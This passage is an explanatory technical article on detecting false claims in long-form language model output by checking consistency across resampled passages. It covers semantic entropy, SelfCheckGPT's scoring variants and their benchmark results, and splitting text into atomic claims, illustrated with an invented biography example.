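# Checking long-form language model text for consistency across samples

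## Why comparing samples is harder for a paragraph than for a short answer

Large language models produce fluent text that is sometimes false. One way to look for the false parts, which requires little beyond the model itself, is to give it the same prompt several times and compare the texts. A detail that stays the same across them is more likely to be right than one that keeps changing. The comparison is fairly simple for questions with one-line answers, and the method has a good record on them. A biography or a summary is harder to compare because it makes many claims at once, and two versions may not make the same ones. The *original passage* is the text being checked, and a *resampled passage* is any further text that the same model generates from the same prompt with random sampling switched on.

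### Sampling, and what disagreement suggests

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. As *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes, the software divides every score by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities. T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a higher value flattens them, a lower value sharpens them, and at T = 0 the software always picks the most probable token.

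Take a model that, for a question about someone's year of birth, gives 1931 a probability of 0.6 and gives 1934 and 1928 a probability of 0.2 each (treating a year as one token, for simplicity). At T = 1, about six samples in ten will contain 1931. At T = 0.5 the figure is 82%, and at T = 2 it is 46%. At T = 0 every sample has 1931 in it, and someone who asks a hundred times will see perfect consistency. The model still puts 40% of its probability on other years, but none of that reaches the output. This is why the checks need a non-zero temperature. (Commercial interfaces do not always return identical text even at T = 0, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an AI company's blog post, but nobody should count on that leftover variation as a fair sample of the model's probabilities.)

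A model tends to spread probability over many answers when its training text doesn't settle the question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the right date is in autumn. If the training text mentions a birthday once or never, the model can't work it out from other facts about the person, and 364 wrong dates look about as plausible as the right one. The paper derives a rough lower bound on errors from this. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a base model (one that has completed only the first stage of training, learning to imitate a large body of text) should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that later training does not fix this because most benchmarks give a point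 for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

Disagreement between samples is statistical evidence that the model lacks knowledge. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) formulated this assumption mathematically in three ways and found support for it on eight datasets, covering question answering, summarisation and writing database queries.

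Resampling can expose errors called *confabulations*. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines these as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. The more common term *hallucination* also covers errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training text repeats a misconception, and resampling does not expose those.

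### Semantic entropy for a short answer

Measuring disagreement requires a test of whether two answers differ in meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) compares meanings using *entailment*. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She was born in Tartu in 1931" entails "She was born in Tartu", but the second does not entail the first. Two texts mean the same if each entails the other.

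A *natural language inference* (NLI) model automates the test by labeling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small compared with most of the language models whose answers it sorts. They gave it the question along with each answer, because "Paris" entails nothing without the question.

The calculation then goes as follows.

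1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten, at temperature 1.
2. Sort the answers into groups that share a meaning. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with one member of every group formed so far. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Compute the *semantic entropy* of the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

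Here the sum runs over the groups c, and p(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. If the model's token probabilities are available, one can estimate p(c) by adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group and rescaling so that the group totals sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues introduced the discrete version for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. In this version, p(c) is the share of the sampled answers in group c. They found that it performs about as well.

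Suppose that five answers to a question about a birth year are 1931, 1931, 1931, 1934 and 1928. They form three groups, with shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so

$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.322 = 0.950 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy used with the natural logarithm. Five identical answers would have an entropy of 0 nats, and five different ones would have an entropy of ln 5, or about 1.609 nats.

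Grouping answers by meaning can change the result substantially. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the exact wordings but 0.33 nats when the two Paris answers are grouped.

### How well it works on short answers

A common measure of accuracy in this field is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and scoring every false item as more suspicious than every true one gives 1.

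*AUC-PR*, also written AUPRC, is the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve is drawn by flagging every item with a score more suspicious than some cut-off, then varying the cut-off. Precision is the share of flagged items that are false, and recall is the share of false items that are flagged. The chance level of AUC-PR is the share of items that belong to the class being detected, so a value of 0.75 is well above chance when 30% of the claims are false but below chance when 80% are.

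Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on sentence-length answers from six models in the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions. Its mean AUROC across the 30 task-model pairs was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true. The test counted every wrong answer as a target, including those that a model repeats consistently, so the figure probably understates how well semantic entropy detects confabulations in particular.

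That result is old, and the models were small by present standards. More recently, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, reported a mean AUROC of 0.76 for their best method and 0.68 for the strongest earlier one. They used other models and other questions, some of them about images, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. They attribute the weakness to the way answers are compared, not to the entropy formula. They took 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, along the lines of "It is Paris." and a longer sentence with the same meaning. NLI models gave these pairs a mean similarity of only 0.29.

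Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping by hand on 300 answers and found it right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. So NLI can work well, and Hoche and colleagues chose pairs that are hard for it. But longer answers differ more in length, and those differences make comparison harder for NLI.

Answers that differ only in detail can also be mistaken for conflicting ones. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, to which some samples answered "1 October 1998" and others "1998". The grouping step put these in separate groups, and the score flagged a confabulation even though the answers didn't conflict. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, measured how often one sampled answer entails another but not vice versa. Based on an NLI model's labels and averaged over eight models, 64% of TriviaQA questions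 and 93% of SQuAD questions had at least one such pair. They credit a general answer to the more specific answers that entail it, which raised AUROC over ordinary semantic entropy by up to about 0.07. They tested this only on short answers.

### What goes wrong with a paragraph

With a paragraph, partial overlap of this sort is the normal case. An invented example, which will serve throughout, makes the trouble easy to see. The original passage is:

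> Marta Ilves, born in Tartu in 1931, studied chemistry at Uppsala.

The same model, from the same prompt, then generates five resampled passages:

- **S1:** Marta Ilves was born in Tartu in 1931 and studied chemistry at Uppsala.
- **S2:** Born in Tartu in 1934, Marta Ilves studied chemistry at Lund.
- **S3:** Marta Ilves studied chemistry. She was born in Tartu in 1931.
- **S4:** Marta Ilves studied chemistry at Uppsala. She was born in Tartu in 1928.
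- **S5:** Marta Ilves, who was born in Tartu in 1931, studied chemistry at Helsinki.

All five samples give Tartu as the birthplace and chemistry as the subject. Three give the year as 1931, one as 1934 and one as 1928, the same counts as in the calculation above. Two name Uppsala as the university, one names Lund, one names Helsinki, and S3 names none. A reader comparing them would trust the birthplace and subject, but have doubts about the year and more doubts about the university.

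We can apply the short-answer method to the five passages as wholes. S1 and S5 each entail S3, but S3 entails neither because it leaves out the university. Every other pair differs in the year, the university or both. No two passages entail each other, so each forms its own group. The semantic entropy is therefore ln 5 = 1.609 nats, the maximum for five samples and the same score that five biographies with no facts in common would get.

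Relaxing the rule to require entailment in only one direction does not help much. S3 would then match both S1 and S5, which name different universities, and the groups would depend on which passage came first. Comparing a new answer with just one member of each group works only because if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C, and this does not hold for passages that only partly agree.

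S3 doesn't mention the university, so it neither supports nor contradicts Uppsala. The omission might reflect uncertainty about the university, or the model might simply have produced a shorter account this time. A short answer to a direct question seldom omits the fact being checked.

Keeping the text up to some point and regenerating only the next sentence several times does not fully solve the matching problem. Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentences often covered different aspects of a person's life, such as family in one sample and profession in another. The entropy is then high, but it reflects uncertainty about which fact comes next and has little to do with whether the facts are right.

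Length also affects the version of semantic entropy that uses token probabilities. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks exponentially with length, and a long passage gets a low probability even when its contents are well established. Averaging over the tokens offsets this, though Farquhar and colleagues concede that the practice has little theoretical justification. Dong and colleagues name both matching content across responses and assigning probabilities as obstacles to extending their own method to long text.

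Experiments on long text mostly support this. In *LUQ*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) correlated a range of existing uncertainty scores with the factual accuracy of biographies written by six models. A good uncertainty score should show a strong negative correlation. Counting the meaning groups among whole passages gave correlations of −0.08 for GPT-4 and −0.12 for GPT-3.5, and reached −0.53 only for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Zhang and colleagues also observed that the usual similarity measures make all pairs of long responses look unexpectedly alike. Strict entailment has the opposite effect on the Marta Ilves passages, but both results are equally unhelpful, because a score that is nearly the same for every prompt cannot distinguish the prompts a model answers accurately from those it doesn't.

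Comparing whole passages may still be enough for someone who only wants to know which biographies in a large set to distrust. In the same experiments, semantic entropy over entire biographies, which Zhang and colleagues could compute for three open models, correlated with accuracy at between −0.51 and −0.59. *Embedding Trust* (2025) converted whole responses of about 500 words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and reports that the spread of these lists predicted overall factual accuracy better than the sentence-based score that Zhang and colleagues had proposed.

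A single score for a whole passage cannot show that one detail, such as the year 1931, is doubtful while another, such as the city of Tartu, is sound. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) explain that one score is enough when the question is who wrote the novel *1984*, but that an answer to "Who is George Orwell?" may mix true claims with invented ones. They call a single score for such an answer "both impractical and undesirable". When they adapted short-answer methods to work claim by claim, the methods still did noticeably worse than on short answers.

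Locating an error means splitting the original passage into smaller units, a step called *decomposition*, and scoring each one. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by the units they use and what they compare those units with. Most methods take one of three approaches. The simplest, used by SelfCheckGPT, scores each sentence of the original passage against the resampled passages. The Marta Ilves passage is a single sentence, so it would still get only one score. A finer approach splits the passage into *atomic claims*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, such as "Marta Ilves was born in 1931", and counts how many resampled passages support each claim. The third approach does not use resampled passages. It turns each claim back into a question, such as "In what year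 was Marta Ilves born?", samples new short answers, and computes their semantic entropy as usual.

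## SelfCheckGPT and the scoring of sentences against resampled passages

The sentence-by-sentence approach comes from *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) by Manakul, Liusie and Gales. They designed it for models that return text without token probabilities, and it needs no database of facts to check against.

The model answers the prompt once at temperature 0, which gives the original passage, and then N = 20 more times at temperature 1. Software splits the original passage into sentences and compares each sentence with every resampled passage. Each comparison yields a number, and in most versions of the method a sentence's score is the average of its 20 numbers. A score of 0 means the sentence is consistent with all 20 resampled passages, and a score of 1 means it is consistent with none.

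Scoring each sentence against a whole resampled passage avoids part of the matching problem. The two passages no longer have to mean the same thing, because the method checks only whether the resampled passage supports the sentence. Extra material in the resampled passage therefore doesn't count against the sentence, but missing material still matters, and versions of the method treat it differently.

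### Five ways to compare a sentence with a passage

Manakul and colleagues tried five kinds of comparison, which range from counting words to asking a language model for a verdict.

The cheapest uses *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The software counts the n-grams in all the resampled passages plus the original one, and from these counts it builds a small language model that gives every token a probability. (Including the original passage ensures that no token in it has a count of zero.) If the j-th token of sentence i has probability $\tilde p_{ij}$ under this small model, and the sentence has J tokens, then the sentence's score is either the average surprise or the largest:

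$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{avg}}(i) = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \ln \tilde p_{ij} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{S}_{\text{max}}(i) = \max_j\,(-\ln \tilde p_{ij})$$

The largest surprise with n = 1 worked best, which means a sentence's score depends on its rarest word. The Marta Ilves passage and its five resampled versions contain 72 words in total. "Uppsala" occurs three times, so its surprise is −ln(3/72) = 3.18. "1931" occurs four times, so its surprise is 2.89. The sentence therefore scores 3.18 because of the university, which is its least certain detail. But the count ignores how a word is used. A resampled passage that made Uppsala her birthplace would still add to the count, and an unusual synonym in the original passage would look like an invented fact.

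Unlike the other four scores, the n-gram score has no upper limit. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses the n-gram version as a baseline and applies an exponential to the average surprise to bring it into a fixed range.

*BERTScore* measures how similar two sentences are by comparing the vectors that a language model (here RoBERTa-Large) computes for their tokens. For each resampled passage, the method finds the sentence $s^n_k$ most similar to the sentence $r_i$ under test, then averages:

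$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{BERT}}(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_k\, \mathcal{B}(r_i, s^n_k)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the BERTScore of the two sentences. The formula uses only one sentence from each resampled passage, so it understates the agreement of S3, where the birth and the studies are in separate sentences. It probably overstates the agreement of S2, which has almost the same wording as the original passage but a different year and university.

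The *question-answering* version generates multiple-choice questions from each sentence. One model writes a question and its answer, such as "In what year was Marta Ilves born?" and "1931", and another adds three wrong options. An answering model picks an option based on the original passage, then again based on each resampled passage. The language model that wrote the biography is not asked these questions. Its answers come only from the resampled passages, unlike in methods that put a reconstructed question to the model.

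If the answer from a resampled passage agrees with the answer from the original one in $N_m$ cases and disagrees in $N_n$, the simplest score for the question is the share of disagreements, $N_n/(N_m+N_n)$. For the year of birth this is 2/5 = 0.4. Manakul and colleagues preferred a version based on Bayes' theorem. It starts from even odds that the sentence is true. It then assumes that answers agree with probability $\beta_2$ when the sentence is true and disagree with probability $\beta_1$ when it is false. They set both to 0.8, which reduces the formula to

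$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{QA}}(i,q) = \frac{4^{N_n}}{4^{N_m}+4^{N_n}}$$

so that every agreement multiplies the odds of truth by four. For the year of birth, the score is 16/(64 + 16) = 0.2. (*Consistency Is the Key* (2025), which re-ran this version as a baseline, set both probabilities to 0.95, and then each agreement multiplies the odds by 19.) A further model estimates whether a resampled passage can answer the question at all, and the counts weight each answer by that estimate. S3 would thus have little influence on a question about the university. There is another difficulty that this weighting does not remove. The wrong options come from the original passage, not from the resampled ones, so "Lund" may not be among the choices when the answering model reads S2. Finally, the method averages over all the questions written for a sentence.

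The *NLI* version feeds a resampled passage and the sentence to an NLI model, DeBERTa-v3-large. It uses only two of the model's three raw outputs, $z_e$ for entailment and $z_c$ for contradiction:

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{NLI}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\exp(z_e)+\exp(z_c)}$$

Dropping the neutral class can give a sentence a middling score even when a resampled passage doesn't address it. Suppose the NLI model gives S3 a probability of 0.90 for neutral, 0.06 for entailment and 0.04 for contradiction. The formula uses only the last two, so the score is 0.04/0.10 = 0.4. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that includes this version, keeps all three classes, so the same passage would count as 0.04, or almost no evidence against the sentence.

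The last version puts the comparison to a language model in a *prompt*. The prompt contains a resampled passage as context, then the sentence, and then the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average:

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{Prompt}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x^n_i$$

where $x^n_i$ is the value of the answer for sentence i and resampled passage n. GPT-3 gave a clear yes or no 98% of the time, but the weaker models that Manakul and colleagues tried, including the first LLaMA, could not do the task. Because the question is about support, a resampled passage that omits part of the sentence should produce a no.

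### The test on GPT-3 biographies

No suitable dataset existed in 2023, so Manakul and colleagues made one. To avoid very obscure subjects, they drew 238 at random from the longest fifth of the test articles in WikiBio, a collection of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, released in 2022) then wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about each subject, for a total of 1,908 sentences.

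Human annotators labelled every sentence, finding major errors in 761 (39.9%), minor errors in 631 (33.1%) and no errors in 516 (27.0%). A sentence with a major error was entirely invented and unrelated to the subject, while one with a minor error contained something false but was still on topic. Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences, and the harsher label was used when they disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.595 on the three labels and 0.748 on whether a sentence contained any error.

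The table gives the main results, with AUC-PR and correlation multiplied by 100, as in the original paper. The token-probability row shows the best result in each column among four measures based on GPT-3's own token probabilities, which SelfCheckGPT does not need.

| Method | Any error, all sentences (AUC-PR) | Major error, harder subset (AUC-PR) | Whole passages (Pearson correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
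| Chance | 72.96 | 29.72 | – |
| Token probabilities | 87.51 | 38.89 | 57.83 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 58.18 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 61.07 |
| Rarest word (n = 1) | 85.63 | 41.04 | 64.71 |
| NLI | 92.50 | 45.17 | 74.14 |
| Prompt | 93.42 | 53.19 | 78.32 |

On the full set of sentences, the prompt and NLI versions clearly score highest. The other three score below the baseline that rates each sentence by its least probable token, so on this measure they offer no gain to someone who has access to token probabilities.

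The figures in the first column make the methods look better than they are, because 73% of the sentences contain an error and chance alone therefore scores 73%. The prompt version gains about three quarters of the 27 points between chance and a perfect score, and the token-probability baseline gains a little over half.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate of false sentences. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false sentences and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. When 73% of sentences are false, 92% of its flags are correct. When only 21.7% are false, 53% of its flags are correct, although it tells true sentences from false ones equally well in both cases.

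Manakul and colleagues also ran a harder test that looked only for major errors. They first removed the 32 of 238 passages in which every sentence was a complete invention, which left 1,632 sentences. The prompt version scored 53.19 against a chance level of 29.72, about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score. NLI fell slightly behind BERTScore, which had come last on the full set. Part of the drop occurs because this test groups sentences with minor errors with the true ones, so a detector loses points for giving them high scores even though they contain something false.

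Another experiment replaced the resampled passages with the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article and kept the same yes/no question. The AUC-PR rose only from 93.42 to 93.59 on all sentences, but from 53.19 to 65.26 on the harder subset. Comparing a sentence with the truth is evidently better than comparing it with 20 more outputs of the same model, but the full set seems too easy to show the difference clearly.

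### Whole passages, fewer samples and other judges

Manakul and colleagues averaged the sentence scores to get a passage score, then compared it with the average of the human labels (0 for no error, 0.5 for a minor error and 1 for a major one). For the prompt version, the Pearson correlation was 0.78 (reported as 78.32). All five versions correlated better with the labels than the token-probability measures did. An average suits someone who wants to know how much of a passage is false, but it can hide one false sentence among nine good ones. *OpenHalDet* instead takes the highest sentence score, which catches the single false sentence but also makes long passages more likely to look suspect, since each extra sentence is another chance of a high score.

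Using four resampled passages instead of 20 lowered the correlation for the prompt version only from 78.32 to 76.47. When GPT-3 judged its own text, also with four passages, the correlation was 73.11, so the model that wrote a passage could check it nearly as well as ChatGPT could. The two judges gave different answers to 18% of the 7,632 questions they were both asked, so some of the noise in a sentence score comes from the judge rather than the resampled passages.

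The prompt version needs a separate call to check each sentence against each resampled passage, which comes to 38,160 calls for this dataset. Manakul and colleagues put the cost at about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT, at 2023 rates, and suggested NLI as the more practical choice.

### Later tests with newer models

These results all come from text written by a 2022 model, in a dataset almost entirely about people. Later work has mostly kept the text and changed the judge. In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) got 93.60 on the full set with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, almost the same as the original 93.42. A longer prompt that gave examples and allowed the judge to draw inferences scored slightly lower, at 93.38. In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) got 94.14 with GPT-4o, prompted to reason before answering.

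The better judge helped more with recognising true sentences. The AUC-PR for finding sentences without errors, where chance is 27.04, rose from 67.09 in the original study to 74.95 with GPT-4o. The correlation for whole passages was slightly lower than in the original, at 76.33. A stronger judge seems worth using, but a 2023 judge could already achieve most of the method's performance on these biographies.

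The text being checked makes a much bigger difference. Sawczyn and colleagues built a second dataset, FavaMultiSamples, from 460 answers that GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model had given to varied requests for information. They generated 20 resampled passages for each answer, but had to use a later version of GPT-3.5 because the original was no longer available. Only 21.7% of the 5,660 sentences contained an error. On this dataset, the prompt version scored 46.91 and the NLI version scored 32.58.

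The fall from 93.60 to 46.91 is partly a base-rate effect, since chance on this dataset is 21.70. The prompt version gets about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score, much the same as on the harder GPT-3 subset, while NLI gets only a seventh of the way. NLI came within a point of the prompt version on the GPT-3 biographies, but it could do worse on other text than that result suggests.

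On the GPT-3 biographies, Sawczyn and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the first five resampled passages. On FavaMultiSamples, detection of false sentences surprisingly got worse as they added more. They suggest that scores from a few samples exaggerate normal variation and that more samples make the scores more conservative, but they did not test this interpretation separately.

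Which model generates the resampled passages also matters. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) applied the prompt version to the same 1,908 sentences, but used four passages resampled from the judging model instead of GPT-3. The AUROC was 0.67 with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), and close to chance with Qwen 2.5 (0.52) and Gemma 3 (0.49). The substitution would plausibly hurt, because if a small model gives a made-up birthplace for an obscure baron and GPT-3 gives a different one, the disagreement reveals little about whether GPT-3 had learned the answer. Weak judging is probably not the main reason for the low scores, since Muhammed and colleagues got an AUC-PR of 92.85 when they used Llama 3.1 at the same size to judge the sentences against GPT-3's own samples. That comparison is rough, because the two studies used different measures and different numbers of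 samples.

The same paper found that after one false sentence, the next ones are more likely to be false. Its method therefore has the judging model write possible next sentences and adds them to the context, which raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.58 with Gemma 3 but left it at 0.52 with Qwen 2.5.

The sentences in a mathematical solution often can't be judged true or false on their own. Muhammed and colleagues therefore scored each solution whole when they tested GPT-4o's answers to 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. With GPT-4o as the judge, the AUC-PR was 93.93 for finding wrong solutions but 24.26 for finding right ones. They conclude that the methods detect errors well but are poor at confirming correct reasoning. Much of this contrast comes from the base rate. About 86% of the solutions had an error, so chance is about 86 for wrong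 solutions and 14 for right ones. Looking for the rarest word, which doesn't check the mathematics, scored 85.69 on wrong solutions, about the same as chance.

### Sentences that mix true and false content

In the Marta Ilves example, the prompt version compares the sentence "Marta Ilves, born in Tartu in 1931, studied chemistry at Uppsala" with five resampled passages. Only S1 supports all of it. S2 gives a different year and university, S3 gives no university, S4 gives a different year, and S5 gives a different university. A careful judge answers no for four of the five passages, so the sentence scores 0.8.

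A reader who sees a score of 0.8 would reasonably suspect the whole sentence, although two of its four facts, the birthplace and the subject, never vary. The score fairly summarizes how often the full combination of facts recurs, but like a score for a whole passage, it does not show where the error is.

The score also depends on where the full stops are. If the model had written "Marta Ilves was born in Tartu in 1931. She studied chemistry at Uppsala", S1, S3 and S5 would support the first sentence, which would score 0.4. S1 and S4 would support the second, which would score 0.6. Both sentences score better than the original one did, although the facts and the evidence are the same.

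Long sentences are at a disadvantage because a resampled passage must support every fact in a sentence to count as supporting it. If each fact appears in 90% of resampled passages, independently of the others, a sentence with one fact scores 0.10 on average and a sentence with four facts scores 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. A cut-off that is right for short sentences will therefore flag too many long ones. The size of the effect will vary, because real facts are not independent and judges may overlook a missing detail. Sentences with several facts are normal, though, and Sawczyn and colleagues extracted an average of 3.24 facts per sentence from the GPT-3 biographies.

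*FActScore* (2023), which introduced a method for checking generated text against a source such as Wikipedia, reports that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences are a problem for SelfCheckGPT and suggest splitting sentences into smaller facts.

A sentence's score does not show which of its facts are consistent with the resampled passages. One GPT-3 biography introduces Kenan Hasagić as a Bosnian professional footballer, born on 28 April 1988, who plays as a midfielder for Željezničar in the Bosnian Premier League. Hasagić is in fact a goalkeeper born on 1 February 1980. The sentence got the worst possible score, 1.0. When Sawczyn and colleagues scored its facts separately against the same resampled passages, the date of birth got 1.00 and the position 0.55, but the nationality got 0.00 and the occupation 0.20.

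Another experiment tested whether listing suspect facts instead of suspect sentences helps a model fix errors. GPT-4o was asked to correct each biography from its own knowledge, with no list of errors, a list of suspect sentences or a list of suspect facts. GPT-4o then judged the results against Wikipedia. The share of factual sentences was 23% with no list, 25% with the list of sentences and 31% with the list of facts.

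## Splitting a passage into atomic claims

To score facts separately, most methods first have a language model list them. The practice spread from *FActScore*, which calls the listed items atomic facts. Earlier work handled partly true sentences in one of two ways. Some researchers added a label for partial support, which is subjective, so annotators often disagree about it. Others counted a sentence as supported only if all of it was, which gives a biography with one error in every sentence the same score as one that is entirely made up.

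### What the extracting model receives and returns

The extracting model need not be the one that wrote the passage. It receives a prompt with instructions, usually some worked examples, and the text to split, and it returns a list of claims. Bouchard and colleagues print a typical prompt in full. They give the whole passage to Gemini 2.5 Flash and instruct it to:

- break every sentence into pieces that each hold a single independent fact, normally in the form "subject + verb + object";
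- put each fact on its own line, after a marker that software can find;
- repeat the original subject instead of using a pronoun;
- write "NONE" if a sentence contains no independent fact.

From the Marta Ilves sentence, "Marta Ilves, born in Tartu in 1931, studied chemistry at Uppsala", a model following these instructions should return four claims:

1. Marta Ilves was born in Tartu.
2. Marta Ilves was born in 1931.
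3. Marta Ilves studied chemistry.
4. Marta Ilves studied at Uppsala.

The model repeats the name in each claim and turns the phrase "born in Tartu in 1931", which has no subject, into two full sentences.

Bouchard and colleagues adapted their prompt from *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024), which also splits a whole response at once, using GPT-4o. Other methods first split the passage into sentences with conventional language software such as spaCy, then prompt the model once per sentence. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in an interactive tool that shows how many resampled passages support each claim. The tool records which sentence each claim came from, so a user can click on a sentence to see its claims. Its prompt is a simplified version of the one in *FActScore*, with one line of instructions and four worked examples.

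In *FActScore*, InstructGPT proposed a list of facts for each biography, and human annotators revised it. The automated version of the method uses InstructGPT's lists unrevised, because the paper found them close to the human-revised ones.

Farquhar and colleagues use the shortest method, splitting each biography with a single prompt. The prompt is an instruction to list the specific factual propositions in the text, each as a separate sentence with its own bullet point, with the added line "Be complete and do not leave any factual claims out." It contains no worked examples and no guidance on pronouns or on how small a claim should be, but Farquhar and colleagues agreed with every list it produced for their 21 biographies.

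### Making claims stand on their own

One of the resampled passages about Marta Ilves reads "Marta Ilves studied chemistry. She was born in Tartu in 1931." If the extracting model is given only the second sentence, it can only produce claims about "she". Replacing the pronoun with the name is an example of *decontextualisation*, rewriting a claim so that it can be understood without the text around it. A leftover pronoun may do little harm in a biography that mentions one person, but if the passage also covers Ilves's mother, "She was born in Tartu" could match a statement about either woman.

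*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that the extraction method in *FActScore* leaves pronouns unresolved. For example, it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. SAFE, an earlier fact-checking system, repairs such claims in a separate revision step and then checks whether each one is relevant. Those steps are slow, and Song and colleagues report that SAFE took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one at a time with GPT-4.

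VeriScore resolves references while extracting claims. It goes through the passage one sentence at a time, giving the model up to three sentences before the current one and one after it as context. Markers show which sentence to extract from. If the passage answers a question, VeriScore puts the question before this context. For other texts, if a paragraph has more than five sentences, it puts the paragraph's first sentence there, since a name may have appeared only at the start.

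Farquhar and colleagues have less need for self-contained claims. When they later prompt a model to write questions about a claim, they include the preceding text again to provide context for pronouns such as "she".

### Leaving out opinions and unverifiable statements

Some sentences contain nothing that a check could find true or false. If a model calls Marta Ilves "an important chemist" in every sample, the phrase will look consistent, but that is little evidence that it is true. The details of a fictional story can change each time the model writes it, so a consistency check would flag most of them even though none is a factual error.

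After extracting claims, Bouchard and colleagues filter them by having a model label each one "objective" or "subjective" in one word. Their instructions describe objective statements as ones that evidence can prove true or false. Signs of a subjective statement include evaluative words such as "good" or "significant" and room for reasonable people to disagree. The filter is needed because the extraction step lets opinions through. One worked example in their extraction prompt lists "Emory University has a strong athletics program" as a fact.

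They keep only the objective claims when they test their scoring methods. They don't filter when they score whole sentences, because a sentence often mixes objective claims with other content.

For VeriScore, Song and colleagues instead tell the model to extract only *verifiable claims*. Each claim describes a single event or state, with identifying details such as time and place. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of the method, adds that a reliable external source such as Wikipedia should be able to confirm or refute the claim. Advice, fiction and subjective opinions are excluded.

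The two filters will sometimes give different results. SAFE extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV" from one text. The claim is worded as an objective fact, so a model given only the claim would probably keep it, although no public source could confirm it. VeriScore can use the surrounding sentences to recognise a personal anecdote or fiction.

The number of claims that VeriScore extracts varies with the type of text, as it should. Song and colleagues found that it extracted an average of 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies, 0.92 from its replies to everyday chatbot requests and 0.03 from its creative stories. They also asked three people to compare VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and choose the one with less unverifiable content. The judges chose SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 comparisons. This test was somewhat unfair to SAFE because, to save time and money,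 Song and colleagues left out its relevance check, which is meant to remove claims not worth checking. VeriScore is still in use, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5.

A claim can also be verifiable but irrelevant. If a biography lists an actress's appearances, the extracting model may add that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show, which is not a fact about her. In the *FActScore* data that Cheng and colleagues used, human annotators had marked 14% of the claims from InstructGPT and 10% of those from ChatGPT as irrelevant. Cheng and colleagues removed these before testing their consistency score. A tool working on new text would need another way to find such claims, since it would not have human labels.

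### How small an atomic claim is

Defining an atomic claim as "one piece of information" does not settle how far to split a passage. "Marta Ilves was born in Tartu in 1931" could reasonably count as one claim, because it describes one event, or as two, because it gives both a place and a year. In practice, how far a passage is split depends on the prompt, and the resulting claims differ greatly in size.

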